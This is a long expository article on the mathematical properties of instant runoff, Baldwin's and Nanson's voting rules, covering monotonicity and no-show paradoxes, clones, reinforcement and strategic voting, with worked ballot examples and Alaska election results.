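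The largest survey is the Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *Empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods*, which covers about 4,000 real elections. Its data site, *Studying RCV methods with real election data*, lists 567 from America, 327 from Australia and 1,128 from Scotland. McCormick (2025), in *Why Mathematicians Love Ranked Choice Voting*, reports that the researchers also ran more than 60 million simulated elections. Instant runoff and Condorcet methods agreed in the overwhelming majority of real elections. The institute thought Condorcet methods might be slightly better on the simulated ballots but preferred instant runoff for practical reasons.

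All these figures come from elections held under other rules. Foley and Maskin warn that some voters may have ranked strategically and, perhaps more seriously, that the voting system can affect who decides to run. A centrist who expects to be eliminated early under instant runoff may never enter the race, and the ballots then won't show the problem.

Instant runoff fails to elect the Condorcet winner more often in simulations. *Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* (2018) tested twelve settings with different numbers of candidates and political dimensions, each with 501 voters and 10,000 trials. Even in the setting most favourable to instant runoff, the Condorcet winner lost in 213 trials, or about one in 47.

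McCune and Wilson's simulations imply a minimum rate at which instant runoff fails to elect the Condorcet winner in polarised electorates. They placed 4,001 voters and three candidates on a line, drawing their positions from two equal clusters centred at −1 and 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. With complete ballots, instant runoff elected the candidate with the lowest Borda score in 8.86 per cent of 100,000 trials. Such an election always has a Condorcet winner, who never has the lowest Borda score, so instant runoff failed to elect the Condorcet winner in at least those trials. With a single central cluster, the minimum is 1.74 per cent.

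When each voter had a 35 per cent chance of naming only a favourite, the two minimums fell to 2.3 and 1.0 per cent (using half points). Both are closer to the rate in contested American elections, but a minimum can fall without the actual rate of misses falling.

### Alaska's system since 2022

Alaska still uses instant-runoff voting, which voters approved in 2020 together with a primary in which all candidates appear on one ballot and the top four advance to the general election. Radio Kenai's *Begich, Bjorkman, Vance Declared Winners After RCV Tabulation* reported that a repeal measure failed in November 2024 by 664 votes out of more than 320,000 in the unofficial count. In the same election, Begich won the House seat from Peltola by instant runoff.

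Lopez (2026), in *Alaska voters aren't ditching ranked choice voting, top-four primaries*, reported that voters rejected repeal again in November 2026. The margin was much wider this time. In the unofficial count of 13 November, repeal lost by 18,655 votes, with 53.52 per cent against and 46.48 per cent in favour (Percival, 2026, *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election*). The measure would have restored party primaries and general elections in which each voter chooses one candidate. It did not let voters choose to keep ranked ballots and count them differently.

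## Monotonicity and participation

Mary Peltola could have lost the Alaska seat she won in August 2022 if 6,000 more voters had ranked her first. Elimination itself causes this problem. Smith proved in 1973 that a winner can lose by gaining support under every rule that eliminates candidates one at a time by position scores, including instant runoff, Baldwin's rule and Coombs's rule. Nanson's rule avoids the problem with three candidates but not with four.

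Participation, the requirement that voters never do better by not voting, is harder to satisfy. No Condorcet-consistent rule meets it in all elections with four or more candidates, and instant runoff fails it even with three.

### How extra votes can cost a candidate the seat

Plurality and the one-round Borda count are monotonic. Moving a candidate up a ballot never adds points to a rival, so a leading candidate stays in the lead. Under an elimination rule, the points in each round determine only who is eliminated. Moving the winner up some ballots improves the winner's head-to-head results, but it also takes points from a rival, who may then be eliminated. The winner may then have to face a candidate who would otherwise have been eliminated, and may lose.

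Miller (2012), in *Closeness Matters*, gives an instant-runoff example with 100 voters, who cast 32 ABC, 38 BCA and 30 CAB:

| First places | A | B | C | Final contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ballots | 32 | 38 | 30 | A beats B 62–38 |
| Nine BCA voters move A to the top | 41 | 29 | 30 | C beats A 59–41 |
| Three BCA voters move B down to second | 32 | 35 | 33 | B beats C 67–33 |

In the second row, A gains nine first places but loses the seat, which Miller calls an upward failure. The third row shows a downward failure. B lost on the original ballots but wins after dropping a place on three of them.

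According to Miller, with three candidates, complete ballots and a large electorate, an upward monotonicity failure is possible if and only if the candidate eliminated first has more than a quarter of the first-place votes and would beat the winner head to head.

To see where the quarter comes from, let A be the winner, C the first candidate eliminated and B the third candidate, and let a, b and c be their first-place votes among n voters. For B to be eliminated instead of C, A must take more than b − c first-place votes from B. But A must still have less than half of the votes, or A wins immediately. So a + b − c < n/2. Since a + b = n − c, this means that c > n/4.

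If C also beats A head to head, the failure can always occur. The BAC voters can move A to the top first. They already prefer A to C, so C's majority over A stays the same. If there are too few of them to get B eliminated, some BCA voters move A to the top as well, and every ballot B has left ranks C second. C gets these ballots when B is eliminated, and A loses with less than half of the votes.

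A Condorcet winner beats every other candidate head to head, so whenever instant runoff eliminates one with more than a quarter of the first-place votes, the election is also open to an upward failure. Begich in Alaska and Montroll in Burlington each had about 29 per cent among the last three candidates, and both elections had such a failure. The 12-voter example does not, because C has exactly a quarter. For A to be eliminated before C, three of A's five first-place votes would have to move to B, which would give B a majority of seven and end the count.

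### Smith's proof for position scores

Smith defeated every scale with a single election. *Theorems about "Point Runoff" single-winner voting systems* reproduces his 37 ballots: 10 ABC, 4 ACB, 3 BAC, 9 BCA, 8 CAB and 3 CBA. The three BAC voters then change to ABC and the three CBA voters to CAB, so that A moves up one place on six ballots. On the scale 1, s, 0, the scores are:

| | Before | After |
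|---|---|---|
| A | 14 + 11s | 17 + 11s |
| B | 12 + 13s | 9 + 13s |
| C | 11 + 13s | 11 + 13s |
| Goes out first | C | B |
| Final contest | A beats B 22–15 | C beats A 20–17 |

The order of removal is the same for every s from 0 to 1, so the example works for instant runoff, Baldwin's rule and Coombs's rule. If the six voters change their ballots one at a time, one of those changes must be the first to stop A from winning, so a single voter can cause a failure. Stopping the count at a majority of first places would not prevent the failure, since A never has more than 17 of the 37.

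Nanson's rule can remove several candidates at once, so it lies outside Smith's class. It elects A both before and after the change. With Borda's 2, 1 and 0 points, the average score is 37. A scores 39 before the change and 45 after it, and neither rival scores above 37 either time.

### Baldwin's rule and the 23-voter example

Baldwin's rule fails monotonicity less often than related rules because it elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Moving the Condorcet winner up on a ballot, or another candidate down, does not change who the Condorcet winner is. A Condorcet-consistent rule can therefore fail monotonicity only when the original ballots have no Condorcet winner.

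Instant runoff lacks this protection even when it elects the Condorcet winner. With 20 ABC, 20 ACB, 31 BAC and 29 CBA voters, B is the Condorcet winner, beating A 60–40 and C 51–49, and instant runoff elects B after eliminating C. But if three ACB voters lower A to second place, A wins, because B then has the fewest first places and is eliminated, and A beats C 68–32.

For Baldwin's rule, a failure needs a majority cycle. The 23-voter example has 6 ACB, 9 BAC, 5 CBA and 3 CAB. A beats C 15–8, C beats B 14–9 and B beats A 14–9. Now let the three CAB voters raise B above A, which turns their ballots into CBA:

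| | A | B | C | Baldwin's rule | Nanson's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 24 | 23 | 22 | C leaves, B beats A 14–9 | A wins |
| After | 21 | 26 | 22 | A leaves, C beats B 14–9 | B wins |

The change gives B three more points but makes B lose the seat. A's score falls below C's, which stays at 22, so A is eliminated and C, the only candidate who can beat B, remains.

The average is 23 in both counts. Before the change, only A is above it. B is exactly at the average, so Nanson's rule removes B along with C and elects A. After the change, only B is above the average, so B wins. The three voters' extra support helps B under Nanson's rule but harms B under Baldwin's.

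### Nanson's rule with three candidates and with four

Felsenthal and Nurmi, in *Monotonicity violations by Borda’s elimination and Nanson’s rules*, proved that Nanson's rule never fails monotonicity with three candidates. The main case is short. Suppose X wins and some voters then move X up:

1. The average score stays the same, because it depends only on the numbers of voters and candidates.
2. X's score rises, so X stays above the average.
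3. No rival's score rises, so a rival who went out in the first round before goes out again.
4. If anyone remains to face X, it is a rival whom X beat before, and X now wins by at least as much.

The argument also applies to new voters who rank X first. Each of them adds two points to X's score, one to the average and at most one to any rival's, so a rival at or below the average stays at or below it.

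Baldwin's rule has no equivalent of the third step. It removes the candidate with the lowest score, so when one candidate's score falls, another who would have been removed can stay in.

With four candidates, the proof for Nanson's rule no longer holds after the first round, because later scores depend on which candidates have been eliminated. Felsenthal and Nurmi show this with 43 ballots: 9 ABDC, 5 ACBD, 2 ACDB, 5 BACD, 9 BDCA and 13 CADB. The five BACD voters then move A to the top.

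| Borda score | A | B | C | D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before, first round | 84 | 65 | 67 | 42 | 64½ |
| Before, second round | 50 | 37 | 42 | out | 43 |
| After, first round | 89 | 60 | 67 | 42 | 64½ |

Before the change, B survives the first round by half a point. B's 23–20 win over C then keeps C below the average in the second round, and A wins. When voters promote A, they cause B to be eliminated in the first round together with D. C then no longer has to face B, and beats A 22–21.

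Baldwin's rule elects C both times, and Felsenthal and Nurmi show that no increase in C's support could make C lose here. They also give a 28-voter election in which Baldwin's rule fails monotonicity and Nanson's does not. So with more than three candidates, each rule can fail in an election where the other does not. In a third election, with 36 voters, both rules switch from C to A when one voter moves C up from third place to second.

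In earlier work, Felsenthal and Nurmi called monotonicity failure "the most serious pathology that may afflict voting procedures" and suggested that it might be enough to reject a rule outright. Their examples are less damaging to Nanson's and Baldwin's rules than this suggests, because most depend on very close contests, and a small shift of votes can turn a cycle into an election with a Condorcet winner, where neither rule can fail. This is less reassuring for small committees, since some of the examples need only 11 to 13 voters.

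### Voters who would do better at home

In 1983, Fishburn and the political scientist Steven Brams described the no-show paradox, in which a voter gets a worse result by casting an honest ballot than by not voting. In *Theorems about "Point Runoff" single-winner voting systems*, Warren D. Smith (no relation to the author of the 1973 paper) gives a small instant-runoff example. Nine voters cast 1 ABC ballot, 3 ACB, 3 BAC and 2 CBA. C is eliminated, and B beats A 5–4. If two more CBA voters join, A and C have four first places each and B has three. B is eliminated and A beats C 7–4, so the two additional votes change the winner from those voters' second choice to their last.

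He offered the example as a proof for every position score, but it works only when s is below ½. At s = ½, the value Baldwin's rule uses, all three candidates tie once the newcomers have voted, so the example proves nothing about that rule.

The 14-voter example shows that Baldwin's rule violates participation. With 6 ACB, 5 BAC and 3 CBA ballots, the rule eliminates C and elects B. If two more CBA voters join, the Borda scores are 17 for A, 15 for B and 16 for C, so B is eliminated and A beats C 11–5. The two new voters prefer B to A, so they get a worse result by voting. Nanson's rule elects A with or without them.

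Voters can even make their first choice lose by voting. In an example from Felsenthal and Nurmi, 5 voters rank the candidates ABC, 4 rank them BCA and 4 rank them CAB. Baldwin's rule removes C and elects A. If two ACB voters join, B has the lowest Borda score and is removed instead, and C then beats A 8–7.

Under Nanson's rule with four candidates, a voter can get a worse result by voting than by abstaining. Felsenthal and Nurmi's profile has 5 BCDA, 4 CDAB and 2 ADBC ballots. The rule removes A, then D, and B beats C 7–4. Adding a twelfth ballot, DABC, raises the average Borda score from 16½ to 18. B's score rises only from 17 to 18, which is no longer above the average, so the rule removes B along with A. C then beats D 9–3 and wins, although the twelfth voter ranked C last and preferred B.

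### Moulin's theorem

Hervé Moulin (1988) proved in *Condorcet's principle implies the no show paradox* that every Condorcet-consistent rule with a single winner, not only Nanson's, fails participation in some election once there are at least four candidates and 25 voters.

Suppose that candidate Y beats candidate X by a margin of m, and that no candidate beats Y by m or more. The proof relies on the fact that a Condorcet-consistent rule that satisfies participation then cannot elect X.

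If the rule did elect X, m − 1 new voters who rank X first and Y second could join. X would have to keep winning, since otherwise these voters would have done better by not voting. But they reduce Y's margin over X to 1. When all ballots are complete, the margins are either all odd or all even, so Y's worst defeat was by at most m − 2, and the new voters turn it into a win by at least 1. Y is then the Condorcet winner, so X cannot keep winning. Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024), in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, give this argument and note that Moulin used a similar one.

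Now take 15 voters with 3 ADBC, 3 ADCB, 4 BCAD and 5 DBCA ballots, and let four CABD voters join them.

| Margin | 15 voters | 19 voters |
|---|---|---|
| A over D | 5 | 9 |
| B over A | 3 | −1 |
| C over A | 3 | 7 |
| B over C | 9 | 5 |
| D over B | 7 | 3 |
| D over C | 7 | 3 |

With 15 voters, B and C cannot win, because D beats each of them by 7 votes and loses only to A, by 5. A beats D by 5 and loses to B and C by only 3, so D cannot win either and the rule must elect A.

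The four new voters rank only C above A, so after they join, the rule must elect A or C. It cannot elect A, because C beats A by 7 and no candidate beats C by more than 5. It cannot elect C, because B beats C by 5 and no candidate beats B by more than 3. No candidate is left, so no such rule exists. The largest electorate in the argument has 25 voters, made up of these 19 and six more who rank A first and C second.

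The problem remains if every ballot has extra candidates at the bottom. When there is only one voter, that voter's first choice must win. Under participation, adding each further voter cannot change the winner from A, B, C or D to a candidate whom everyone ranks below those four.

Keyvan Kardel later reduced the number of voters needed to 21, and Brandt, Geist and Peters reduced it to 12 in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (2016). They wrote the two requirements as a very large logical formula and ran a SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to make a formula true. The solver showed that this is impossible for 12 voters, and they turned its output into a proof that a person can check.

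With four candidates, twelve is the lowest number of voters for which no Condorcet-consistent rule satisfies participation. For up to 11 voters, the solver found a Condorcet-consistent rule that satisfies participation and always elects from the Smith set. The rule is a table that lists a winner for each of 1,204,215 sets of pairwise margins. It agrees with maximin, which elects the candidate whose worst defeat is narrowest, in 99.8 per cent of them. A committee of eleven could in principle use the rule, but nobody could explain its choices except by referring to the table.

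More familiar rules fail participation with fewer voters. Maximin fails with four candidates and seven voters, however it breaks ties. Rules that elect the top candidate of a Kemeny ranking fail with four voters.

Allowing tied results raises the number of voters at which the conflict begins, to 17 if voters judge a tie by the best candidate in it and to 14 if they judge it by the worst. Duddy (2014), in *Condorcet's principle and the strong no-show paradoxes*, shows that if voters may rank candidates equal and there are at least four candidates, every Condorcet-consistent rule has some elections in which casting a ballot makes the voter's first choice lose and others in which it makes the voter's last choice win.

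Every Condorcet-consistent method therefore fails participation when there are enough candidates. Instant runoff also fails it, despite not being Condorcet-consistent, so its supporters cannot use Moulin's theorem as an argument against Condorcet methods alone. The one-round Borda count satisfies participation, because a voter who prefers X to Y always gives X more points than Y, but it sometimes fails to elect the Condorcet winner.

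### Rules that satisfy participation with three candidates

Moulin's theorem needs a fourth candidate. With three, he showed that maximin with a fixed order for breaking ties is Condorcet-consistent and satisfies participation.

Brandt, Dong and Peters found that several other rules do as well, including Nanson's rule and leximin, which applies maximin and breaks ties by comparing the candidates' next-worst margins. This assumes that voters judge a tied result by their favorite among the tied candidates.

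They also proved, conversely, that a Condorcet-consistent rule for three candidates must always choose from maximin's winners if it satisfies participation in this sense and gives the same result when every ballot is doubled. Baldwin's rule does not always choose from them, since in the 14-voter example it elects B, who lost to C by four votes, although A's only defeat was by two. The theorem therefore implies that Baldwin's rule fails participation in some elections, and adding the two CBA voters to this example produces one such failure.

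Choosing from maximin's winners is necessary but not sufficient for participation. The strict Nanson rule, which keeps candidates whose Borda score is exactly average, meets that condition but still violates participation. If six voters cast 2 ACB, 2 BAC and 2 CBA, all three candidates tie. Adding a CAB voter puts C above the average, A at it and B below it. The strict rule and Baldwin's rule both remove only B, and A then beats C 4–3, so the new voter's first choice goes from sharing the win to losing. Nanson's own rule avoids this failure because it also removes candidates at the average, which eliminates A and B together and elects C.

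For three candidates, Brandt, Dong and Peters single out Nanson's rule by the following conditions, together with neutrality and the requirement that doubling every ballot changes nothing:

- The result depends only on the pairwise margins.
- The rule satisfies participation when voters judge ties by their favourite among the winners.
- If there are intermediate Condorcet winners, who lose to nobody and beat somebody, the rule elects exactly those candidates.
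- If two candidates share the win and a voter who ranks them next to each other swaps them, the one who moves up wins alone.

The third condition separates Nanson's rule from leximin. With one ABC ballot, one ACB ballot and two CAB ballots, A and C tie 2–2, A beats B 4–0 and C beats B 3–1. Nanson's rule leaves A and C tied, since neither has lost to anyone. Leximin elects A because A beat B by more than C did. People who want a decisive rule may prefer leximin, while those who think the margin over a third candidate should never decide between two unbeaten candidates may prefer Nanson's.

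### How often the failures occur

Supporters of instant runoff have long argued that monotonicity failures almost never happen. Miller cites Allard's 1996 estimate that such elections across the United Kingdom would produce fewer than one failure a century.

The theoretical estimates are much higher. Felsenthal and Nurmi collect figures for three candidates and a very large electorate under the impartial anonymous culture model:

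| Rule | Monotonicity failure, upward or downward | No-show paradox |
|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 5.74% | 4.08% |
| Coombs's rule without a stop | 11.65% | 4.25% |
| Baldwin's rule | 4.40% | 2.43% |
| Nanson's rule | 0 | 0 |

The zeros follow from the proofs for three candidates. The percentages count elections in which some change of ballots would produce the failure, whether or not voters made such a change. Felsenthal and Nurmi call the model unrealistic and use it only to compare rules.

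The figure for Baldwin's rule looks low because cycles are rare. In this model 93.75 per cent of elections have a Condorcet winner, and all of the rule's monotonicity failures occur in the other 6.25 per cent. About 70 per cent of the elections without a Condorcet winner are therefore vulnerable to such a failure. Felsenthal and Nurmi knew of no estimates for Baldwin's or Nanson's rule with more than three candidates.

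Under instant runoff, the frequency of monotonicity failures depends most on how close the race is. *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections* reviews estimates of this frequency for races in which each of the top three candidates has more than a quarter of the first places. The estimates range from 10 per cent in a spatial model to 51 per cent for a virtual three-way tie under the two impartial culture models. One partly empirical analysis found that about 20 per cent of past French presidential elections, which use a two-round runoff, probably had a monotonicity failure. Allard's figure and these estimates can both be reasonable if few contests are close three-way races, but a low overall rate is a poor guide to how often failures occur in the races where the choice of rule matters.

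The no-show paradox becomes much more common under instant runoff when many candidates stand along a left-right line. Mohsin (2026), in *The No-show Paradox in Single Transferable Vote under One-dimensional Preferences*, simulated such elections and looked for any group of voters, of any size, who could all have gained by abstaining. With nine candidates, about 95 per cent of elections had such a group in two of his four models. One model spaced the candidates equally and scattered the voters evenly. The other drew single-peaked rankings so that each candidate was equally likely to be a voter's favourite.

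Voters near the ends of the line cause many of these participation failures. Their favourite has enough votes to outlast the neighbouring candidate, but not enough to win. If some of these voters stay at home, their favourite is eliminated early and the favourite's remaining ballots transfer to the neighbouring candidate, who may then win the seat.

Condorcet-consistent rules avoid the no-show paradox when voters' preferences fit on a line. Suppose A is the Condorcet winner and some voters who prefer B to A stay at home. A's margin over B grows, so B still cannot be the Condorcet winner. The remaining voters' preferences still fit on a line, so there is still a Condorcet winner (apart from ties), and the rule elects that candidate. The conflict in Moulin's theorem depends on majority cycles, which these preferences exclude.

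Finding a group that gains usually requires knowing every ballot, which no voter does. Mohsin therefore also tested small groups of identical voters in 10,000 simulated elections with five equally spaced candidates, A to E. The table shows what happened when three of them abstained:

| Ballot of the three abstainers | Better result for them | Worse result for them |
|---|---|---|
| ABCDE | 6.8% | 10.2% |
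| BACDE | 14.1% | 1.2% |
| BCADE | 5.8% | 7.7% |
| CBDAE | 2.0% | 16.6% |

Voters whose favourite stood next to the end gained from voting far more often than they lost if they ranked the end candidate second. If they ranked the middle candidate second, they lost slightly more often than they gained. Voters who favoured the middle candidate had good reason to vote. The electorates were so small that a single abstention changed the winner in up to 8 per cent of cases, so three voters would change the winner of a public election far less often.

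## Clones, reversed ballots, merged electorates and strategic voting

In the 14-voter example with 6 ACB, 5 BAC and 3 CBA ballots, Nanson's rule elects A and Baldwin's rule elects B. The example also produces failures of clone independence and reversal symmetry. Both failures depend on a majority cycle, which voters can sometimes create on purpose by ranking candidates insincerely.

### Adding a near-identical candidate

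Two candidates from the same party with the same platform are clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. Nanson's and Baldwin's rules fail clone independence.

Suppose B's party adds a candidate B′, and B is ahead of B′ on 9 of the 14 ballots. Alternatively, suppose C's party adds a candidate C′, and C and C′ are each ahead on seven ballots. The Borda scores are:

| | A | B | B′ | C | C′ | Average |
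|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ballots | 17 | 13 | – | 12 | – | 14 |
| B has a clone | 23 | 22 | 18 | 21 | – | 21 |
| C has a clone | 28 | 18 | – | 19 | 19 | 21 |

When B has a clone, B′, Nanson's rule removes B′ and C, and B then beats A 8–6. B's win over B′ lifts B above the average, so B's party wins the seat by running a weaker second candidate. When C has a clone, C′, Baldwin's rule removes B first instead of C, because B now loses 9–5 to two candidates instead of one. A then beats both C and C′ 11–3. The extra candidate hurts the three voters who rank C first, because they prefer B to A.

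The strict Nanson rule elects A in all three rows, but a clone can change its winner in other elections. In the earlier eight-voter election, with 3 ACB, 3 BAC and 2 CBA ballots, it elects B, whose score equals the average. Adding an evenly matched clone of C pushes B below the average, and A wins.

None of these rules can fail if there was a Condorcet winner before the clones entered. If the clones replace some other candidate, the Condorcet winner still beats everyone. If they replace the Condorcet winner, each of them beats every outsider, so one of them wins by the two-group theorem. The one-round Borda count can fail even when there was a Condorcet winner. With 3 ABC and 2 BCA ballots, B and C are clones, and B wins with 7 points to A's 6, although A would beat B 3–2 if C withdrew.

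Instant runoff is independent of clones, apart from ties. Voters rank the clones next to one another, so when a clone is eliminated, its ballots pass to another clone as long as one remains. This leaves the outsiders' totals unchanged, and the clones together hold the votes that a single clone would have had. An outsider eliminated while several clones remain has fewer votes than any of them, so it would also have been eliminated against a single clone. The outsiders are therefore eliminated in the same order as they would be against a single clone, and the last clone faces the same opponents.

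This guarantee covers only exact clones. The two Republicans in Alaska, Palin and Begich, were not exact clones because 19,119 voters ranked Peltola between them, and Begich would have won the seat if Palin had not run. Green-Armytage and colleagues point out that when there is a Condorcet winner, no losing candidate can change the result of a Condorcet-consistent rule by withdrawing. Plain instant runoff therefore gives candidates more reason to leave a race than a version that first checks for a Condorcet winner.

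### Turning every ballot upside down

A rule that elects the same candidate from the original and the reversed ballots in effect chooses that candidate as both the best and the worst. In the 14-voter example, the reversed ballots are 6 BCA, 5 CAB and 3 ABC.

| | Original ballots | Reversed ballots |
|---|---|---|
| First places for A, B, C | 6, 5, 3 | 3, 6, 5 |
| Borda scores of A, B, C | 17, 13, 12 | 11, 15, 16 |
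| Instant runoff and Baldwin's rule | C leaves, B beats A 8–6 | A leaves, B beats C 9–5 |
| Nanson's rule | B and C leave, A wins | A leaves, B beats C 9–5 |

B wins both times under instant runoff and Baldwin's rule. Nanson's rule avoids this, and the proof takes two lines:

1. An outright winner under Nanson's rule has a positive centred Borda score in the first round.
2. Reversing the ballots changes the sign of every margin, so that score becomes negative and the candidate leaves at once.

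The proof fails when a winner under the strict Nanson rule starts exactly at the average score, as B does in the eight-voter election. On the reversed ballots, B is again at the average, only A falls below it, and B wins again by beating C 5–3. *Manipulation of Nanson's and Baldwin's Rules* states that Nanson's rule has reversal symmetry, which is true of Nanson's own version but not of the strict version that the paper describes.

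Baldwin's rule can elect the same candidate from the original and reversed ballots only when there is no Condorcet winner, because it always elects a Condorcet winner and reversal turns that candidate into a Condorcet loser, which it never elects. With three candidates and no tied contests, instant runoff also elects the same candidate from both only when there is no Condorcet winner, even though it sometimes rejects the Condorcet winner. Suppose C is the Condorcet winner, A is the Condorcet loser and B wins both counts. The original count must drop C first, since C would beat B in the final round, and the reversed count must drop A first for the same reason. So C has no more first places than A, and A has no more last places than C. With three candidates, a centred score is twice the difference between first and last places. It is positive for a Condorcet winner and negative for a Condorcet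 loser, so C has more first places than last places and A has fewer. Together, these give A's last places ≤ C's last places < C's first places ≤ A's first places < A's last places, which is impossible.

### Combining two electorates

Under reinforcement, a candidate who wins in each of two districts must also win when officials count all the ballots together. Rules that add up points in a single round satisfy it, since a candidate with the most points in each district also has the most in total. Goto and Nakada recount that Young made a version of this property the central condition in his 1974 characterisation of the Borda count as a rule for choosing winners.

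Young and Levenglick showed in 1978 that reinforcement conflicts with Condorcet consistency. Suppose one district casts 2 ABC, 2 BCA and 2 CAB, which is a perfect cycle. Some candidate wins or shares the win there, and by symmetry we can call that candidate A. If a second district casts 2 ACB and 1 CAB, A is its Condorcet winner, so reinforcement requires A to win the combined election. But on the nine combined ballots C beats both A and B 5–4, so a Condorcet-consistent rule must elect C.

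This already means that Nanson's and Baldwin's rules fail reinforcement. Goto and Nakada prove that every recursive Borda rule fails it, including those that are not Condorcet-consistent. Their first district has 4 BAC, 4 CBA and 4 ACB ballots, and their second has 3 ABC, 1 CAB and 2 BCA.

| | First district | Second district | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 4–8 | 4–2 | 8–10 |
| A against C | 8–4 | 3–3 | 11–7 |
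| B against C | 4–8 | 5–1 | 9–9 |
| Centred scores of A, B, C | 0, 0, 0 | +2, +2, −4 | +2, +2, −4 |
| Result | Three-way tie | C leaves, A beats B | C leaves, B beats A |

Candidate A ties for first place in the first district and wins the second outright, but loses when the ballots are combined. The first district adds nothing to the centred scores, so C goes out first, as it does in the second district alone. The first district's 8–4 majority for B over A then reverses the result of the final contest.

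Under instant runoff, a candidate can win each of two districts but lose when their ballots are counted together. This happens to A when the east of a town casts 4 ABC, 6 BAC and 3 CAB ballots, and the west casts 4 ABC, 3 BAC and 6 CAB.

| First places | A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 4 | 6 | 3 | C leaves, A beats B 7–6 |
| West | 4 | 3 | 6 | B leaves, A beats C 7–6 |
| Whole town | 8 | 9 | 9 | A leaves, B beats C 17–9 |

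A is eliminated first in the combined count because a different rival was weakest in each half of the town. A is the Condorcet winner in both halves and therefore beats every rival in the combined count too, so any Condorcet-consistent rule would elect A in all three counts. These rules can violate reinforcement only if at least one district has no Condorcet winner.

### Adding lower choices to a ballot

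Under instant runoff, adding lower choices to a ballot never harms a candidate already listed, a property called later-no-harm. Woodall (1997), in *Monotonicity of single-seat preferential election rules*, points out that this holds only if officials break ties at random. If they broke ties by looking ahead to later preferences, those preferences could harm a voter's favourite.

He also proved that no Condorcet-consistent rule satisfies later-no-harm if voters may leave names off their ballots. In one of his examples, fifteen voters cast 2 ACB, 2 BAC and 2 CBA ballots, plus three naming only A, three only B and three only C. The ballots are symmetric between the candidates, so a fair rule gives each a one-in-three chance. If the three voters who named only A complete their ballots as ABC, B beats A 7–5 and C 8–7. B is then the Condorcet winner, so the names these voters added below A have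 reduced A's chance to zero.

Nanson's and Baldwin's rules therefore fail the criterion, at least with the half preferences that make them Condorcet-consistent on incomplete ballots. Woodall concludes that Condorcet consistency is undesirable when voters may rank only some of the candidates. The same election can also support the opposite conclusion, because the three voters' new preference for B over C turns a 7–5 win for C into an 8–7 win for B, and a rule that ignores this preference overrules a majority.

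Instant runoff satisfies later-no-harm, mutual majority and later-no-help, under which adding a lower choice cannot help a candidate already listed. Woodall proved that no rule with all three properties can satisfy either monotonicity or participation. A reform that made instant runoff monotonic would therefore have to give up at least one of the three.

### Burying a rival

Voters bury a rival by ranking that candidate below someone they like less. This can help a voter's favourite under Borda scoring but not under instant runoff.

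Suppose seven voters honestly rank the candidates 2 ACB, 3 BCA and 2 CBA. C is the Condorcet winner, beating B 4–3 and A 5–2. If B's three supporters move C to last place, their ballots become BAC, and the Borda scores are 7 for A, 8 for B and 6 for C. Baldwin's rule then drops C, and B beats A 5–2. Nanson's rule drops both A and C because neither scores above the average of 7, so B wins under this rule too.

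It can also backfire. Suppose 14 voters honestly cast 6 ACB, 5 BCA and 3 CBA. C is again the Condorcet winner, and if all five of B's supporters bury C, the ballots become those of the 14-voter example. The result depends on how many of them take part:

| B's supporters who bury C | A | B | C | Baldwin's rule elects | Nanson's rule elects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 13 | 17 | C | C |
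| Two | 14 | 13 | 15 | A | C |
| Three | 15 | 13 | 14 | A | A |
| Five | 17 | 13 | 12 | B | A |

Under Baldwin's rule, the tactic works only if all five voters join in. If two or three do, B is eliminated first and A, their last choice, wins. Under Nanson's rule, the tactic cannot work because B's score stays at 13, below the average of 14. But Nanson's rule is not always safer. In the seven-voter election, it elects B if just two of the three voters bury C, while Baldwin's rule does so only if all three bury C.

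The usual tactic under instant runoff is compromising, which means moving an acceptable candidate to first place to stop a worse one. In Alaska, 34,049 voters ranked Palin first and Begich second. If 2,582 of them had ranked Begich first, Palin would have been eliminated before him and he would have beaten Peltola. Compromising can work whenever instant runoff fails to elect a Condorcet winner, because a majority prefers that candidate to the actual winner and could elect that candidate by ranking him or her first.

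### How hard it is to work out a strategic ballot

In *Manipulation of Nanson's and Baldwin's Rules*, Narodytska, Walsh and Xia proved that deciding whether one voter who knows all the other ballots can make a chosen candidate win is NP-complete under both rules. Under the one-round Borda count, a single voter can solve the same problem quickly.

The proof for Baldwin's rule uses nearly the same exact-cover construction as the later proof about breaking ties. Here, though, each candidate who represents a triple starts one point above the favoured candidate, and the strategic voter chooses which of these candidates are eliminated early by ranking them at the bottom.

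With few candidates, the problem becomes hard only if some votes carry more weight than others, as at a shareholders' meeting. A coalition then needs to decide how to divide its weight among different ballots. Coleman and Teague proved that this is NP-hard under Baldwin's rule with three candidates. Under Nanson's rule, it is easy with three candidates, because the coalition need only try the two ballots that rank its favourite first. With four candidates, it is NP-complete under Nanson's rule. In the proof for four candidates, the coalition must give two rivals exactly equal support, which means splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with the same sum.

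Bartholdi and Orlin proved in 1991 that the one-voter manipulation problem is also NP-hard for instant runoff, and Davies and colleagues proved the same for both versions of Coombs's rule. Davies and colleagues also constructed artificial rules for which adding elimination makes manipulation no harder, or even makes it easy.

These results mean only that no known method for finding a manipulation is fast on every election as the number of candidates grows, so a typical election may still be easy to manipulate. With three candidates, a single voter has only six possible ballots, and with ten, a computer can try all 3,628,800.

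Narodytska, Walsh and Xia therefore tested five quick methods on elections with five candidates and five honest voters. The simplest method adds ballots until the favourite wins, each ranking the favourite first and the others in reverse order of their current Borda scores. An exhaustive search found the smallest coalition that could make the favourite win, and the table shows how often the best quick method matched that size.

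| Honest ballots | Baldwin's rule | Nanson's rule | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 75.8% | 78.0% | 99.8% |
| Random, but tending to resemble one another | 83.4% | 79.8% | 99.9% |

Nanson and Baldwin voting are harder to manipulate by this measure, but a miss means only that the method used more strategic voters than necessary. With 128 candidates and 128 random honest ballots, the simplest method needed about 12 strategic voters on average under either rule.

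Computational hardness may give little protection against strategic voting. In *Complexity of and Algorithms for the Manipulation of Borda, Nanson's and Baldwin's*, Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues (2014) proved that manipulating the Borda count is NP-hard with just two strategic voters, yet their quick methods found the smallest successful coalition 99 per cent of the time.

### How often a coalition could change the result

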